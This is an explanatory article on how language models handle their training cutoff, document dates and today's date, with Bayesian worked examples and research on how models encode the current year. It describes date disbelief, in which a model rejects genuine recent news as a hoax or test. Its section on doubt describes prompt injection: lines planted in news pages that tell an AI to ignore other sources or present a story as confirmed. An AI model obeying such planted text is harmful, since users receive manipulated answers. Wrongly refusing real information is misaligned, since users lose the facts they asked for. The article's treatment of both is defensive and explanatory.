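# How language models should reason about document dates and their own training cutoff

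## What are a training cutoff, a document date and the present date?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A developer trains a model on an enormous collection of text that stops at some date, then keeps the model in service for months or years. Its knowledge doesn't update during that time, so it is often given documents newer than its training data, such as this morning's news or the manual for a product that did not exist when training ended. To handle these documents well, the model has to distinguish between the date its training data ends, the date on the document, and today's date.

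### How a model learns and what it reads later

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer has the model predict each next word in the collected text from the words before it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to improve the predictions. After pretraining, a model can continue a newspaper article convincingly, but according to documentation from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, it is not very good at answering questions or following instructions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers to a wide range of requests. SFT teaches the model how to respond as an assistant more than it teaches facts about the world.

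Once the model is in use, its parameters no longer change, so anything new has to reach it as text in the prompt, the material it reads before it answers. Some of that text is the system prompt, which Anthropic (2026) describes as standing instructions to the model. The developer places it before the conversation, and it often includes today's date. Other text comes from retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a web search or the user's own files and adds them to the prompt. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recommends both kinds of search to developers to bridge the gap between a model's training cutoff and current events. A retrieved article informs the current answer but doesn't change the parameters, so the model won't have it in a new conversation with search switched off.

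The fixed parameters are also why a model has no clock. They are stored in a file that is the same a year after release as it was on the first day. Given identical prompts on 1 July and on 6 December, the model computes the same probabilities for the next word. The computer that runs it has a clock, but the model receives the time only if somebody puts it into the text. Slashdot's *Why Can't ChatGPT Tell Time?* reports that Yervant Kulbashian, an AI robotics expert, speaking to The Verge, compared the model to a castaway on an island with plenty of books and no watch. Every clock check also uses up some of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can hold at once. One line with the date takes up very little of it, but checking the time at every step of a long job takes up more.

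The answers to many questions depend on the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of who the president is, and most people would notice that this answer can go out of date. The problem is harder to notice in a case from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 by asking indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model answered from older, laxer American standards and expressed no doubt. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, about four months after the model's training data probably ended. The question didn't mention time, and the model had not learned that the standards it relied on were old.

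### Training cutoff, reliable cutoff, effective cutoff

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. Developers often also publish a more cautious date, the reliable knowledge cutoff, up to which they regard the model's knowledge as dependable. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines this as the date "through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable" and lists the training data cutoff separately. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data five months later, in July 2025.

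Neither date is an exact boundary. Anthropic's summary of the training data for another model, Claude Opus 5, gives a web-crawling period that runs to July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), though the company lists that model's reliable cutoff as May. The data may well include some pages from the summer.

Both dates come from the developer and cover the model as a whole. The effective cutoff is measured, and it is the date at which the model's knowledge of a particular subject ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Dated Data*. They define it for a given source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To find it, they feed the model the same articles as they stood in successive months and look for the month whose wording the model predicts best. One model can have many effective cutoffs, some years before the official date. Their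 example is a layperson who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

Whichever cutoff one uses, a model's knowledge is already out of date when the model is released. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, two months after its training data ended, and has committed not to retire it before September 2027. By then, its newest training data will be fourteen months old.

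### Why the last months before the cutoff are thin

A model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026 will have learned much less about June 2026 than about June 2024, because few pages about the more recent month will exist by then. Coverage of a month starts with that month's news and continues for years in court cases, annual reports, encyclopedia entries, research papers and passing mentions in other articles. For example, an engineer writing at tianpan.co (2026) notes that by 2023 there were far more pages about the events of 2020 than there had been in 2020 itself.

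Let w(a) be the amount of text that people publish about a given month when a months have passed since it. For a month that lies k months before the cutoff month, the training data then contains w(0) + w(1) + … + w(k). If the cutoff is in June 2026, that sum has twenty-five terms for June 2024 and one for June 2026. So even if people eventually write exactly as much about both months, the training data includes two years of follow-up on June 2024 and only the first reports on June 2026.

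*From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) covers a large set of documents about disasters. Only 67 of the 6,426 documents with a known publication year, about 1%, came out before 2000. But 778 of the 3,485 disaster records with a usable date, more than a fifth, concern events before 2000, because later reports use old disasters as case studies and background. Disaster specialists probably look back more than most people who write for the web, so these proportions will not carry over to a general training set, but such a set will also contain later documents that describe earlier events.

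Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year follows the word "In" in the two collections of training text behind OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Although the pretraining data runs to December 2023, the most common year was 2008 in the larger, general collection and 2010 in the smaller, curated one. The delay before people write about a year probably doesn't fully explain such a long lag. Reporters seldom name the current year, so this method undercounts recent news. New web crawls also bring in a good deal of old text, as Cheng and colleagues found in several open training sets.

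The imbalance seems to affect models' answers. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) assembled about 20,000 questions whose correct answers had changed several times since 2000, and tested Llama 2 on a set of them. Its training data ended in September 2022, but its answers agreed best with the facts of 2019. The researchers suspected that recent years get less exposure in pretraining, but left checking the data itself for later work. All these figures concern years, and none directly measures the final few months before a cutoff. The arithmetic still implies that a model with a June 2026 cutoff should remember little of May and June 2026.

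### Where a document's date can fall

Most of what follows uses one example. In it, a model has a training cutoff at the end of June 2026. On 6 December 2026, a user asks it about a government minister. The model searches the web and finds an article dated November 2026 that reports the minister's resignation. These dates are realistic. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave June 2026 as the cutoff for all four of the company's then-current models.

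In this example, 6 December is the present date, the real date on which someone is using the model. If the system prompt includes a date, that is the stated date. It should match the present date but sometimes doesn't, for instance because a programmer typed it in once and never updated it. November 2026 is the document date, the date given on the article, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose first that the search had returned a page dated March 2025, well before the cutoff. The training data may include that page or others on the same events, so the model can check the page against what it remembers. It would be surprising if the page described an enormous event that the model had no memory of, but much less so if the event were minor or fell in the last months before the cutoff, which the training data covers thinly. If the page mentioned something that happened in 2026, somebody must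 have edited it since or the date must be wrong. The most common problem with older pages is that they are stale, meaning that they were right once but events have overtaken them, like last year's price list. Pages written after the cutoff can also go stale. An August 2026 profile of the minister in office is newer than anything the model learned from, but it is stale by December.

The November article is a post-cutoff document, meaning that it was written after the model's training data ended. Its date falls between the cutoff and the present, which is normal. People published an immense number of pages between 1 July and 6 December, and web search exists largely to find recent pages like these. As expected, the model learned nothing about the resignation in training. If it could recall an unpredictable November event in detail, that would suggest that its real cutoff was later than the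 official one. The article may still be wrong, as any article may be.

A page dated March 2027 can't have been written then if today is 6 December 2026. Often the explanation is mundane, such as a magazine cover date later than the day the issue went on sale, or an ambiguous format like 7/12/2026, which means 12 July to an American reader and 7 December to a British one. The page might also be fiction or a forgery, or its date might be correct and the reader wrong about the present date. A date mentioned in a document can also differ from the date the document was written. For example, a budget for 2027 that a government published in October 2026 is an ordinary post-cutoff document.

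To tell a post-cutoff document from one dated in the future, a model needs the present date, which it cannot get from its parameters. If no date is stated, or the model does not accept the stated one, it may treat the latest time it can recall from training as today. A model that assumes it is June 2026 will place the November article five months in the future. A future date really is a sign that something is wrong, but this article only appears to have one because the model has the wrong present date.

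### Two opposite errors

One error is to reject true new material, which deprives the user of the information the search was meant to find. In the example, the model would tell the user that the minister is still in office and that the article must be a hoax, satire or speculative fiction. Or it might read the article but still answer with information from June. This error is called date disbelief when the model makes it because it doubts that the present date is real, whether the doubt appears in its reasoning or its answer. Such a model may also conclude that someone invented the situation to test it. Researchers call a model's belief or statement that it is being tested, and not serving a real user, evaluation awareness.

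The opposite error is to accept any document with a recent date. Anybody can put a false date on a document. Some websites renew the "last updated" line on pages whose content has not changed in years, and a person who wants to plant a false story will give it a recent date. If the minister had not resigned, a model that always accepted the newest document would have replaced a correct belief with a false one and reported it as the latest news.

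A blanket rule against either error makes the other more likely. A model told to trust search results over memory will accept the November article, but it will also accept a forgery with the same date. Telling it to suspect anything it cannot confirm from memory will make it reject the forgery along with all the real news since June. For the same reason, a test that contains only genuine recent articles cannot distinguish a model with good judgment from one that believes everything it reads.

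## What should a model conclude from a document dated after its cutoff?

A model can usually conclude very little from the date alone. A model with a June cutoff has no more reason to doubt a November article about a minister than anyone else reading the news that week. It should judge the article by who published it and whether other reports agree. But a model will only see the date as ordinary if it has a reasonable idea of when it is running, which it may have to work out without a clock.

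### Estimating the present date

If the prompt contains a date from a reliable source, the model should use it. Otherwise it can estimate:

present date = training cutoff + lag from cutoff to release + time already in service

A model can't learn its own lag or time in service from its training data, because both come after the data ends. It can estimate them using typical values from older models described in the data.

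Developers publish most of the dates in the table below. For OpenAI's models, the cutoffs come from its reference pages *GPT-4o*, *GPT-5*, *GPT-5.5* and *Models*, and the shutdown dates from its list of deprecated models. GPT-5's release date comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and GPT-6 Astra's from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* each give a model's cutoff, release and retirement dates, as does Anthropic's page for Fable 5.1. The remaining dates come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), an independent guide whose author checked developers' documentation. Where a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the count starts at the end of that month.

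| Model | Cutoff | Release | End of service | Months after cutoff, from release to end of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 October 2023 | 13 May 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 7 to 39 |
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 10 to 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 10 to 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | not announced | 5 or more |
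| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | not announced | 16 or more |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2027 at the earliest | 4 to at least 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | not announced | 4 or more |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2027 at the earliest | 2 to at least 14 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both came out about ten months after their cutoffs. Most of the 2026 models in the table came out two to five months after theirs. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a large exception, because Google kept the January 2025 cutoff for successive Gemini 3 models. How much the lag has shrunk also depends on which cutoff one counts from. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The guide lists its reliable cutoff as January 2025 and its training cutoff as July 2025, so its lag was either eight months or two.

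Even if a model is released soon after its cutoff, the present date may be much later, because the model stays in use after release. Companies that build on a model often fix their software to one version to keep its behaviour the same, and model developers keep old versions running for them. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* imply a service life of about 12 months for Claude Opus 4.1, 22 for Claude Opus 3 and 25 for Claude Haiku 3. GPT-5 will have run for 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026.

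If a model is equally likely to be running on any day of its service life, the natural single guess for today's date is the midpoint. For GPT-5 that is 9 April 2026, eighteen months after its cutoff. Always guessing this date would never have been wrong by much more than eight months, while assuming that today was the cutoff date would have been wrong by ten months on GPT-5's first day and twenty-six on its last. Nobody knew the shutdown date when OpenAI trained GPT-5, but the seven-month lag between GPT-4o's cutoff and release was already public by September 2024. Adding that lag and half of an assumed year in service to GPT-5's cutoff gives the end of October 2025, which also falls within GPT-5's service life.

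For Claude Fable 5.1, adding the two-month lag and six months, half of the guaranteed year in service, to the June 2026 cutoff puts the guess for the current date at the start of March 2027, eight months after the cutoff. The model in the running example has the same cutoff. If it used this estimate on 6 December 2026, its guess would be three months too late, but the error would do no harm here because an article from November 2026 would still look normal.

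A model's estimate of the current date should stay approximate. Use is probably heavier early in a model's life, before its successor arrives, which is a reason to guess an earlier date. But some models stay available for a long time, as GPT-4o did, which is a reason to guess a later one. The cutoff itself is a poor guess either way, because even pre-release testing happens after the training data ends.

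A model can also use the dates on documents to correct its estimate of today's date. If an article dated 20 November 2026 is genuine, today is that date or later. If a search for general news returns many pages from the first days of December and nothing newer, today is probably in early December. A model that is sure it already knows the date would reject these results because of their dates.

### A worked example with Bayes' theorem

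The cost of a wrong assumption about today can be put in numbers. Suppose that 95% of the pages a search tool returns are genuine and 5% are fabrications, and that half of the fabrications carry a date after the model's cutoff. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a page with such a date is a fabrication:

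P(fabricated | date) = P(date | fabricated) × P(fabricated) ÷ [P(date | fabricated) × P(fabricated) + P(date | genuine) × P(genuine)]

The model's idea of today enters through P(date | genuine), the share of genuine pages that it expects to carry a post-cutoff date. A model that takes its cutoff for today expects almost none, perhaps 0.1% to allow for misprints. It then calculates:

0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) = 0.025 ÷ 0.02595 ≈ 96%

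A model that allows for the time since its cutoff might expect half of all genuine pages to be newer than its training data. Its result is:

0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.025 ÷ 0.5 = 5%

Both calculations are arithmetically correct and start with the same trust in the search tool. They differ only in their assumptions about today's date, but that difference raises a 5% suspicion to near certainty. Gemini 3 reasoned in a similar way about real search results.

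The 5% also depends on the question and on who might want to fake the answer. Forgers may prefer recent dates, and if 90% of fabrications carried one, the suspicion would rise from 5% to about 9%. For a question about current news, most genuine results will be recent. If 80% of them were, and half of the fabrications still were, the suspicion would fall to about 3%. A recent date can therefore count slightly for or against a page, but the suspicion can't come close to 96% unless the model also believes that almost no time has passed since its cutoff.

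The model also doesn't have to be sure that time has passed. If it estimates a 50% chance that today is well after its cutoff, the probability of fabrication is about 10%. Even a one-in-ten chance lowers it to 34%.

A second or third page dated after its cutoff should help a model that started from the wrong date. Suppose the model gives only a 1% chance that much time has passed. If much time has passed, half of all pages will carry post-cutoff dates. If it hasn't, only about 2.6% will, nearly all of them fabrications. Each independent page with such a date therefore multiplies the odds that much time has passed by about 19. The probability is 16% after one page, 79% after two, and about 99% after three. A model that starts at 0% stays there however many such pages it reads, and has to explain each one as a fake.

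That calculation assumes that the pages come from unconnected sources. Somebody could have fabricated them all together, for instance to test the model, and a model can reasonably consider this because developers do test models on invented material. It should account for this possibility in its starting probability that a page is fabricated. If the model had good reason to think that half the pages it sees are invented, it would start at 50%. A post-cutoff date that is equally common among real and invented pages would leave that probability unchanged, so the model would need some other sign that this particular conversation was a test.

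### Date, authenticity and truth

A model that decides the November article's date is impossible can easily go on to call the article a forgery and then tell the user that the minister is still in office. These are separate judgments about whether the date is possible, whether the document is authentic, and whether its contents are true.

The model can tell whether the article's date is possible by comparing it with today's date, without knowing anything about the minister. If the article is dated 20 November and today is 6 December, the date is possible, though it may still be false.

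A document is authentic if it comes from the publisher and time it appears to come from. To check this, the model can look at the web address, see whether the publisher's own site carries the document, and see whether other pages cite it. A post-cutoff date is little evidence either way, because both real and forged documents can carry one.

An authentic article can still be false, because newspapers make mistakes and a government press office may issue a misleading statement. A fake news page may also carry a true headline, copied by a criminal to get people to click on a bad link. So if the model discovers that the article is a forgery, it should go back to what it would have thought about the resignation without the article.

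This does not make it certain that the minister is still in office. If ministers in that country last two years on average, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the minister of late June has left by 6 December, whether or not anybody has written a fake article about it. A model with no search results should therefore name the person who held the post in June and add that this may have changed. Anthropic asks for nearly the same thing in the instructions it places before conversations with Claude Fable 5.1, published as *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). For questions such as who holds an office now, Claude is to give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be out of date and point to web search.

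An authentic document can also be out of date, like the August profile of the minister. When two documents disagree, the model should check whether they describe the same time before deciding that one is wrong.

### Why ignorance means little after the cutoff

"I would have heard about that" is often a good argument, but it depends on the news being almost certain to reach the person making it. A Londoner who has never heard of a bridge collapsing in central London in 2019 is right to be sceptical of a claim that one did. Somebody who spent 2019 at an Antarctic research station with no radio would not have the same reason for doubt.

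For a model, the strength of the argument depends on how likely the model is to have no memory of an event that did happen. Suppose a model assigns a report a 95% probability of being true based on the source alone, but has no memory of the event. The figures in this table are again illustrative, and they assume that a model never remembers an event that did not happen.

| What the report describes | Chance of no memory if it happened | Probability that the report is true |
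|---|---|---|
| A widely reported event two years before the cutoff | 1% | 16% |
| A widely reported event in the last month before the cutoff | 50% | 90% |
| A minor local event two years before the cutoff | 90% | 94% |
| Any event after the cutoff | 100% | 95% |

If a document reports an event after the model's cutoff, the model would have no memory of it whether or not it happened, so its ignorance isn't evidence against the report. For an event dated two years before the cutoff, having no memory of it is strong evidence against a famous event but almost none against an obscure one. The size of the event matters only when the training data could have covered it. A model whose cutoff is before November 2026 therefore shouldn't doubt a dramatic claim from that month on the grounds that it would have heard about it.

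If a model has no information about an event after its cutoff, that is usually very weak evidence against the event rather than no evidence, because the training data may include a little about the weeks after the cutoff. Some events are also discussed before they happen. If a report says that a country held its long-scheduled election in August 2026, it would be odd for a model with a June cutoff to have no information about the preparations.

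A model's ignorance of an event can also be weak evidence against it well before the official cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists a cutoff of March 2026 for the model but notes that in some domains its knowledge may go no further than January 2025. In those domains, not knowing about a reported event from December 2025 is hardly stronger evidence against it than not knowing about one from December 2026. A model should therefore use its effective cutoff for the subject, and if it isn't sure of that date, it should give less weight to its ignorance throughout the period in doubt.

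Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5.1 apply the same principle to users' claims. Claude is to answer as a very well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from the present, and it "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify without search. That is the right response to a claim offered without evidence, but a retrieved article is evidence, and a model that refused to draw any conclusion from three good newspapers would be too cautious.

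Not knowing about an event is also different from having information that contradicts it. The model's memory that the minister was in office in June is consistent with a resignation in November, since people can only resign from posts they hold. The article would conflict with the model's memory if the model remembered that the minister had died in 2024.

A model can use its memory to check new documents, because nearly every post-cutoff article makes some claims about the time before the cutoff. The report of the resignation will probably mention when the minister took office, which party they belong to and what they did before, and the model can compare these details with what it learned in training. A careless forger may get some of them wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than an error, since a careful forger will get them right, but checking is still worthwhile because it takes little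 effort.

### What should raise doubt

A date later than a trusted clock is a warning sign. The small probability from the Bayesian example is justified here, because very few genuine pages carry a future date. Fabrications with future dates are probably rare too, since a forger has little to gain from one. If only one fabrication in twenty carries such a date, against one genuine page in a thousand, the probability of fabrication is about 72%. The model should then examine the page more closely, and it may well find a misprint or a magazine cover date. This reasoning requires a reliable clock, and a date that software reads from the computer's clock is much better evidence than a date in the document itself or the model's own sense of what year it is. The model should also allow a day for time zones, because it can already be 7 December in Tokyo when it is still 6 December in New York.

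The model should also doubt a story that only one source reports. A minister's resignation normally produces dozens of reports within hours, so if an article about one is two weeks old and a new search finds no other reports, something is wrong. The argument from ignorance works here because a search engine in December covers November, which the model's memory does not. It is weaker for small stories, which only one reporter may ever cover, and for a story that broke ten minutes ago. The model should count twenty websites that reprint the same agency report as one source, because if the agency was wrong, all twenty are wrong.

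Other recent documents may contradict the article. If one newspaper reports that the minister resigned on 20 November and another describes the same minister opening a hospital in an official capacity on 25 November, they can hardly both be right unless the minister stayed on until a successor took over. An August profile that calls them "the minister" doesn't contradict the resignation, and neither does the model's memory, which is older still. A claim about November is best compared with documents from late November and December, and the government's own list of ministers would probably settle the question.

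A model should be suspicious of a document that contains orders for it, whatever the document's date. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that somebody plants in a document to make a model follow the planter's instructions. News reports are written for people, so they shouldn't contain a line telling an AI system to ignore other sources or to present the story as confirmed. The model should not follow such a line, and should look for the facts elsewhere. It still shouldn't conclude that the report is false, since the order may come from a reader's comment at the foot of a genuine page. Anthropic's instructions include a related warning that users can add tagged passages to their messages and falsely attribute them to the company.

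None of these reasons for doubt depends on the training cutoff, and a person with up-to-date knowledge would use the same ones.

### Does this make a model easy to deceive?

A security-minded reader might object that this approach helps forgers. Developers publish their models' cutoffs, so a forger can date a false story after the cutoff, and the model then can't reject it for being absent from its training data. A model that distrusted every post-cutoff document would at least be safe from this trick.

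The objection is right that the model loses a defence after its cutoff. It could check a story about an invented resignation in 2024 against what it remembers of that year, but it has no such memories for November 2026. Distrusting the date doesn't restore the defence, because real news from after the cutoff has the same dates as the forgeries. In the illustrative example above, 1,000 search results include 475 genuine pages and 25 fabrications with post-cutoff dates. A model that rejects them all loses 475 genuine pages to avoid 25 fabrications, and it still accepts the other 25 fabrications, which have older dates. If forgers learned that models behaved like this, they could put an older date on a story too small for the model to remember, and the model would accept it.

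Checks work much better when real stories are more likely than false ones to pass them. Suppose a second, independent report exists for 90% of the genuine stories, but forgers manage to plant one for only 10% of theirs. A model that requires a second report would then keep about 428 of the 475 genuine pages and let through two or three of the 25 fabrications. The real percentages will depend on the subject and on how hard the forgers try, but a rule based on the cutoff date would not separate real stories from false ones comparably well at any setting.

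A determined forger can defeat this check too by building several websites that appear unconnected. This would probably fool the model, as it would a well-informed person who had been away since June. How much the model should check depends on how the information will be used. If the user only wants to know who the minister is, the model can say that the minister resigned in November and give the newspaper's name and the report's date, so that the user can judge the source. If the user has asked it to do something hard to undo, such as sending a confidential file to the minister's successor, one article is not enough. The model should first look for confirmation on the government's own site, and ask the user if it finds none.

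## What do models know about their own cutoff and the current year?

A model with no date in its prompt can estimate one from its training cutoff, if it has a rough estimate of that cutoff. It can learn its cutoff in more than one way, and the results may conflict. For example, a model could write about 2022 as if it were the current year, give the year as 2023 when asked, and have learned a good deal about 2024.

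### The year in a model's grammar

People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2040 there will be", so a model that learns to predict text also learns which years go with which tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues used this to find the year that a model treats as the present. They prompted it with "In 2023 there", varied the year, and compared the combined probability of "was" and "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" and "will". They grouped present and future together because English also uses the present tense for planned events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". On average, these five words accounted for more than 90% of the next-word probability in every model.

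The researchers define the associative current year, or tense year for short, as the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms. In this invented example it is 2023:

| Start of the sentence | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 80% | 14% |
| In 2022 there | 62% | 31% |
| In 2023 there | 41% | 52% |
| In 2024 there | 15% | 78% |

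In 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no later training, the tense year was off from the year of the pretraining cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It was exactly right for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. It may tend to be early because, in a collection that ends in December 2023, for example, much of the text about 2023 was written before or during that year and so uses the present or future tense.

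Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months. More than half of that error came from the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose data ends in December 2023 but whose choice of tense pointed to January 2029. The basic pattern also appeared in other sentences, including some with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

Because OLMo 2's training data is public, the researchers could look for the source of the tense year. Ai2 pretrained the model on a large general collection and then on a smaller curated one. The tense year of the 1-billion-parameter version was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. A simple count of the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in samples of the two collections gave tense years of 2020 and 2024. The model's tense year therefore seems to reflect how its training text uses tenses.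 It changed little in later training.

### The year a model gives when asked

In the second test, Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the year directly. They wrote ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" For base models, they used unfinished sentences instead, such as "Today, the year is". They averaged the ten answers and rounded to a whole year to get the declarative current year, or declared year. If seven prompts produced 2016 and three produced 2012, the average would be 2014.8 and the declared year 2015.

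The base versions of OLMo 2 gave years from 2011 to 2016, although their training data ran to 2023, and the answers varied a lot with the wording of the prompt. The models assigned a probability of only about 5% to the year they gave. After SFT, every prompt produced 2023, with an average probability of 60% in the smaller model and 53% in the larger. 2023 was also the most common year in the SFT examples.

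SFT might have settled the answer by teaching the model to follow instructions, or by showing it many examples that mention 2023. To find out which, the researchers repeated SFT on the smaller model with altered data. They first removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples and no years. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, but with a probability of only 19%. They then trained eight other versions, each on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount. Adding 200 years produced a model that answered 2223, and the other seven also came within a year of their targets. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the years in the examples determined which year the model gave.

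### Where the model computes each year

A model could use the same internal record of the present both to choose a tense and to state the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by changing its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a prompt.

For the tense year, they ran pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They copied part of the activations from the second run into the first and checked whether "was" changed to "will", which would show that the copied part carried the information that determines the tense. Copying a single direction in the activations was enough, at the last token of the year and from about the 4th to the 22nd layer. Copying a random direction produced the target tense only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where both years already called for the same tense. The mechanism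 resembles how models recall facts, such as which country a city is in.

To see which of the model's components the declared year depended on, the researchers set the output of some of them to zero, one word and five layers at a time. The important words and layers differed between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and differed again when the prompt asked for today's date. The first word often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. The researchers found no mechanism shared by the different ways of asking, and none that matched the mechanism for tense.

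This suggests that correcting one year may leave the other unchanged. The experiments covered only one model, so they don't prove that the two have nothing in common.

### Trying to change both years

The researchers then tried three ways of changing the year that the smaller OLMo 2 treats as the present: stating the year in the system prompt, repeating SFT on data with shifted years, and editing the model's parameters directly. They edited the declared year and the tense year separately because the editing methods change specific associations. The table shows the results for three of the target years, with the declared year first and the tense year second.

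| Method | Target 2008 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 2008, 2020 | 2029, 2029 | 2058, 2030 |
| SFT on shifted years | 2008, 2020 | 2030, 2029 | 2058, 2050 |
| Edit aimed at the declared year | 2008, 2022 | 2029, 2022 | 2058, 2022 |
| Edit aimed at the tense year | 2023, 2005 | 2023, 2029 | 2023, 2060 |

The system prompt worked best for the declared year. The model in the first row was trained with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" during SFT. When the researchers replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250, the model gave the substituted year 94.6% of the time. A version without that training did so 50.7% of the time. But even in the model with that training, the tense year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases.

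SFT on shifted years moved the tense year further, but not reliably. The tense year came within three years of the targets 2017, 2029 and 2041, and within eight of 2058. It stayed at 2020 for the targets 1988, 2005 and 2008, and was 2022 for the target 2223. Directly editing the tense year brought it within six years of all eight targets but left the declared year at 2022 or 2023. Edits to the declared year hit every target exactly but left the tense year between 2020 and 2023.

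### What this means for a model told today's date

The 1.7% figure probably understates how useful a stated date is. It corresponds to six of the 351 target years, and no developer would put most of those 351 years in a prompt. The tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must be among those twelve targets. The prompt therefore gave the right tense year for about half of the targets near the model's own time. The experiment shows that a prompt can't make this small model write as though it were 1950 or 2200, but it doesn't show that a prompt fails to move the model forward by a year or two, which is all a real system prompt usually has to do.

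Size alone doesn't predict whether a model will adopt the date it is given. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the same prompts on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. Qwen3.5-27B repeated the stated year every time, and its tense year matched in 53% of cases. The 4-billion-parameter version also repeated the stated year every time, but its tense year matched in less than 1% of cases. Gemma 3 27B repeated the stated year in only 30% of cases, compared with 99% for the 12-billion-parameter version.

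Including the date 6 December 2026 in the system prompt is still clearly worthwhile for the model with the June 2026 cutoff. But a correct answer to "What year is it?" doesn't prove that the model will use the date everywhere. It could answer 2026 and, a few sentences later, describe November 2026 as still to come.

Such a model would not necessarily call the November article a forgery. The researchers tested whether models prefer "will" or "was" after three words, not whether models with an old tense year reject recent documents. They tested only open models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. A current commercial model has much more training and can often reason at length before it answers, so it could detect that its wording doesn't fit the stated date.

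Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to predict American economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions from months that had already passed, and to state whether it already knew each outcome. It claimed to know 39% of them. When the researchers added an instruction to assume that today was the last day of the month before, this fell to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. As in OLMo 2, a smaller model, the date in the prompt changed what the model stated much more than what it had learned. But following a pretend date in the past would have required GPT-5 to forget things, while a true date after the cutoff only requires a model to allow for news it has missed.

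Newer models do respond to dates in other ways. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly summaries of economic data, with or without the date, and asked them to forecast the market's direction. Jia measured how much more often a model forecast a fall in crisis months, such as late 2008, than in calm years. Adding the date widened this difference in all six of the 2026 models and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models where Jia could measure it. One of the 2026 models uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so the effect doesn't require a large model. The date seems to help the model retrieve what it learned about that period in training. A date after its cutoff can't do this, because its training data doesn't cover that period.

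### How researchers measure an effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, to find which month's version of a source a model matches best. Their Wikipedia test covered 5,000 heavily edited pages from 2016 to 2023. RedPajama, an open model, was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it predicted the versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from before 2023, mostly as copies on other websites that the developers' software had failed to remove as duplicates.

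Models trained on the Pile, an older open collection, closely matched their official Wikipedia date of March 2020. The Pile's creators had included the Wikipedia copy from that date three times, which gave it more weight than stray older copies. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on a version of the Pile without these repeats best matched an earlier date. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model's knowledge older.

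On the 13 base models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that this method missed the pretraining cutoff by 2.71 years on average, about three times the error of the tense test. The comparison is a little unfair, because perplexity on Wikipedia shows which version of a page dominates the data, and the newest text may be years more recent. A user who wants to know whether the model knows the current tax code needs the date of the dominant version, while the date of the newest text is more useful to a model working out today's date.

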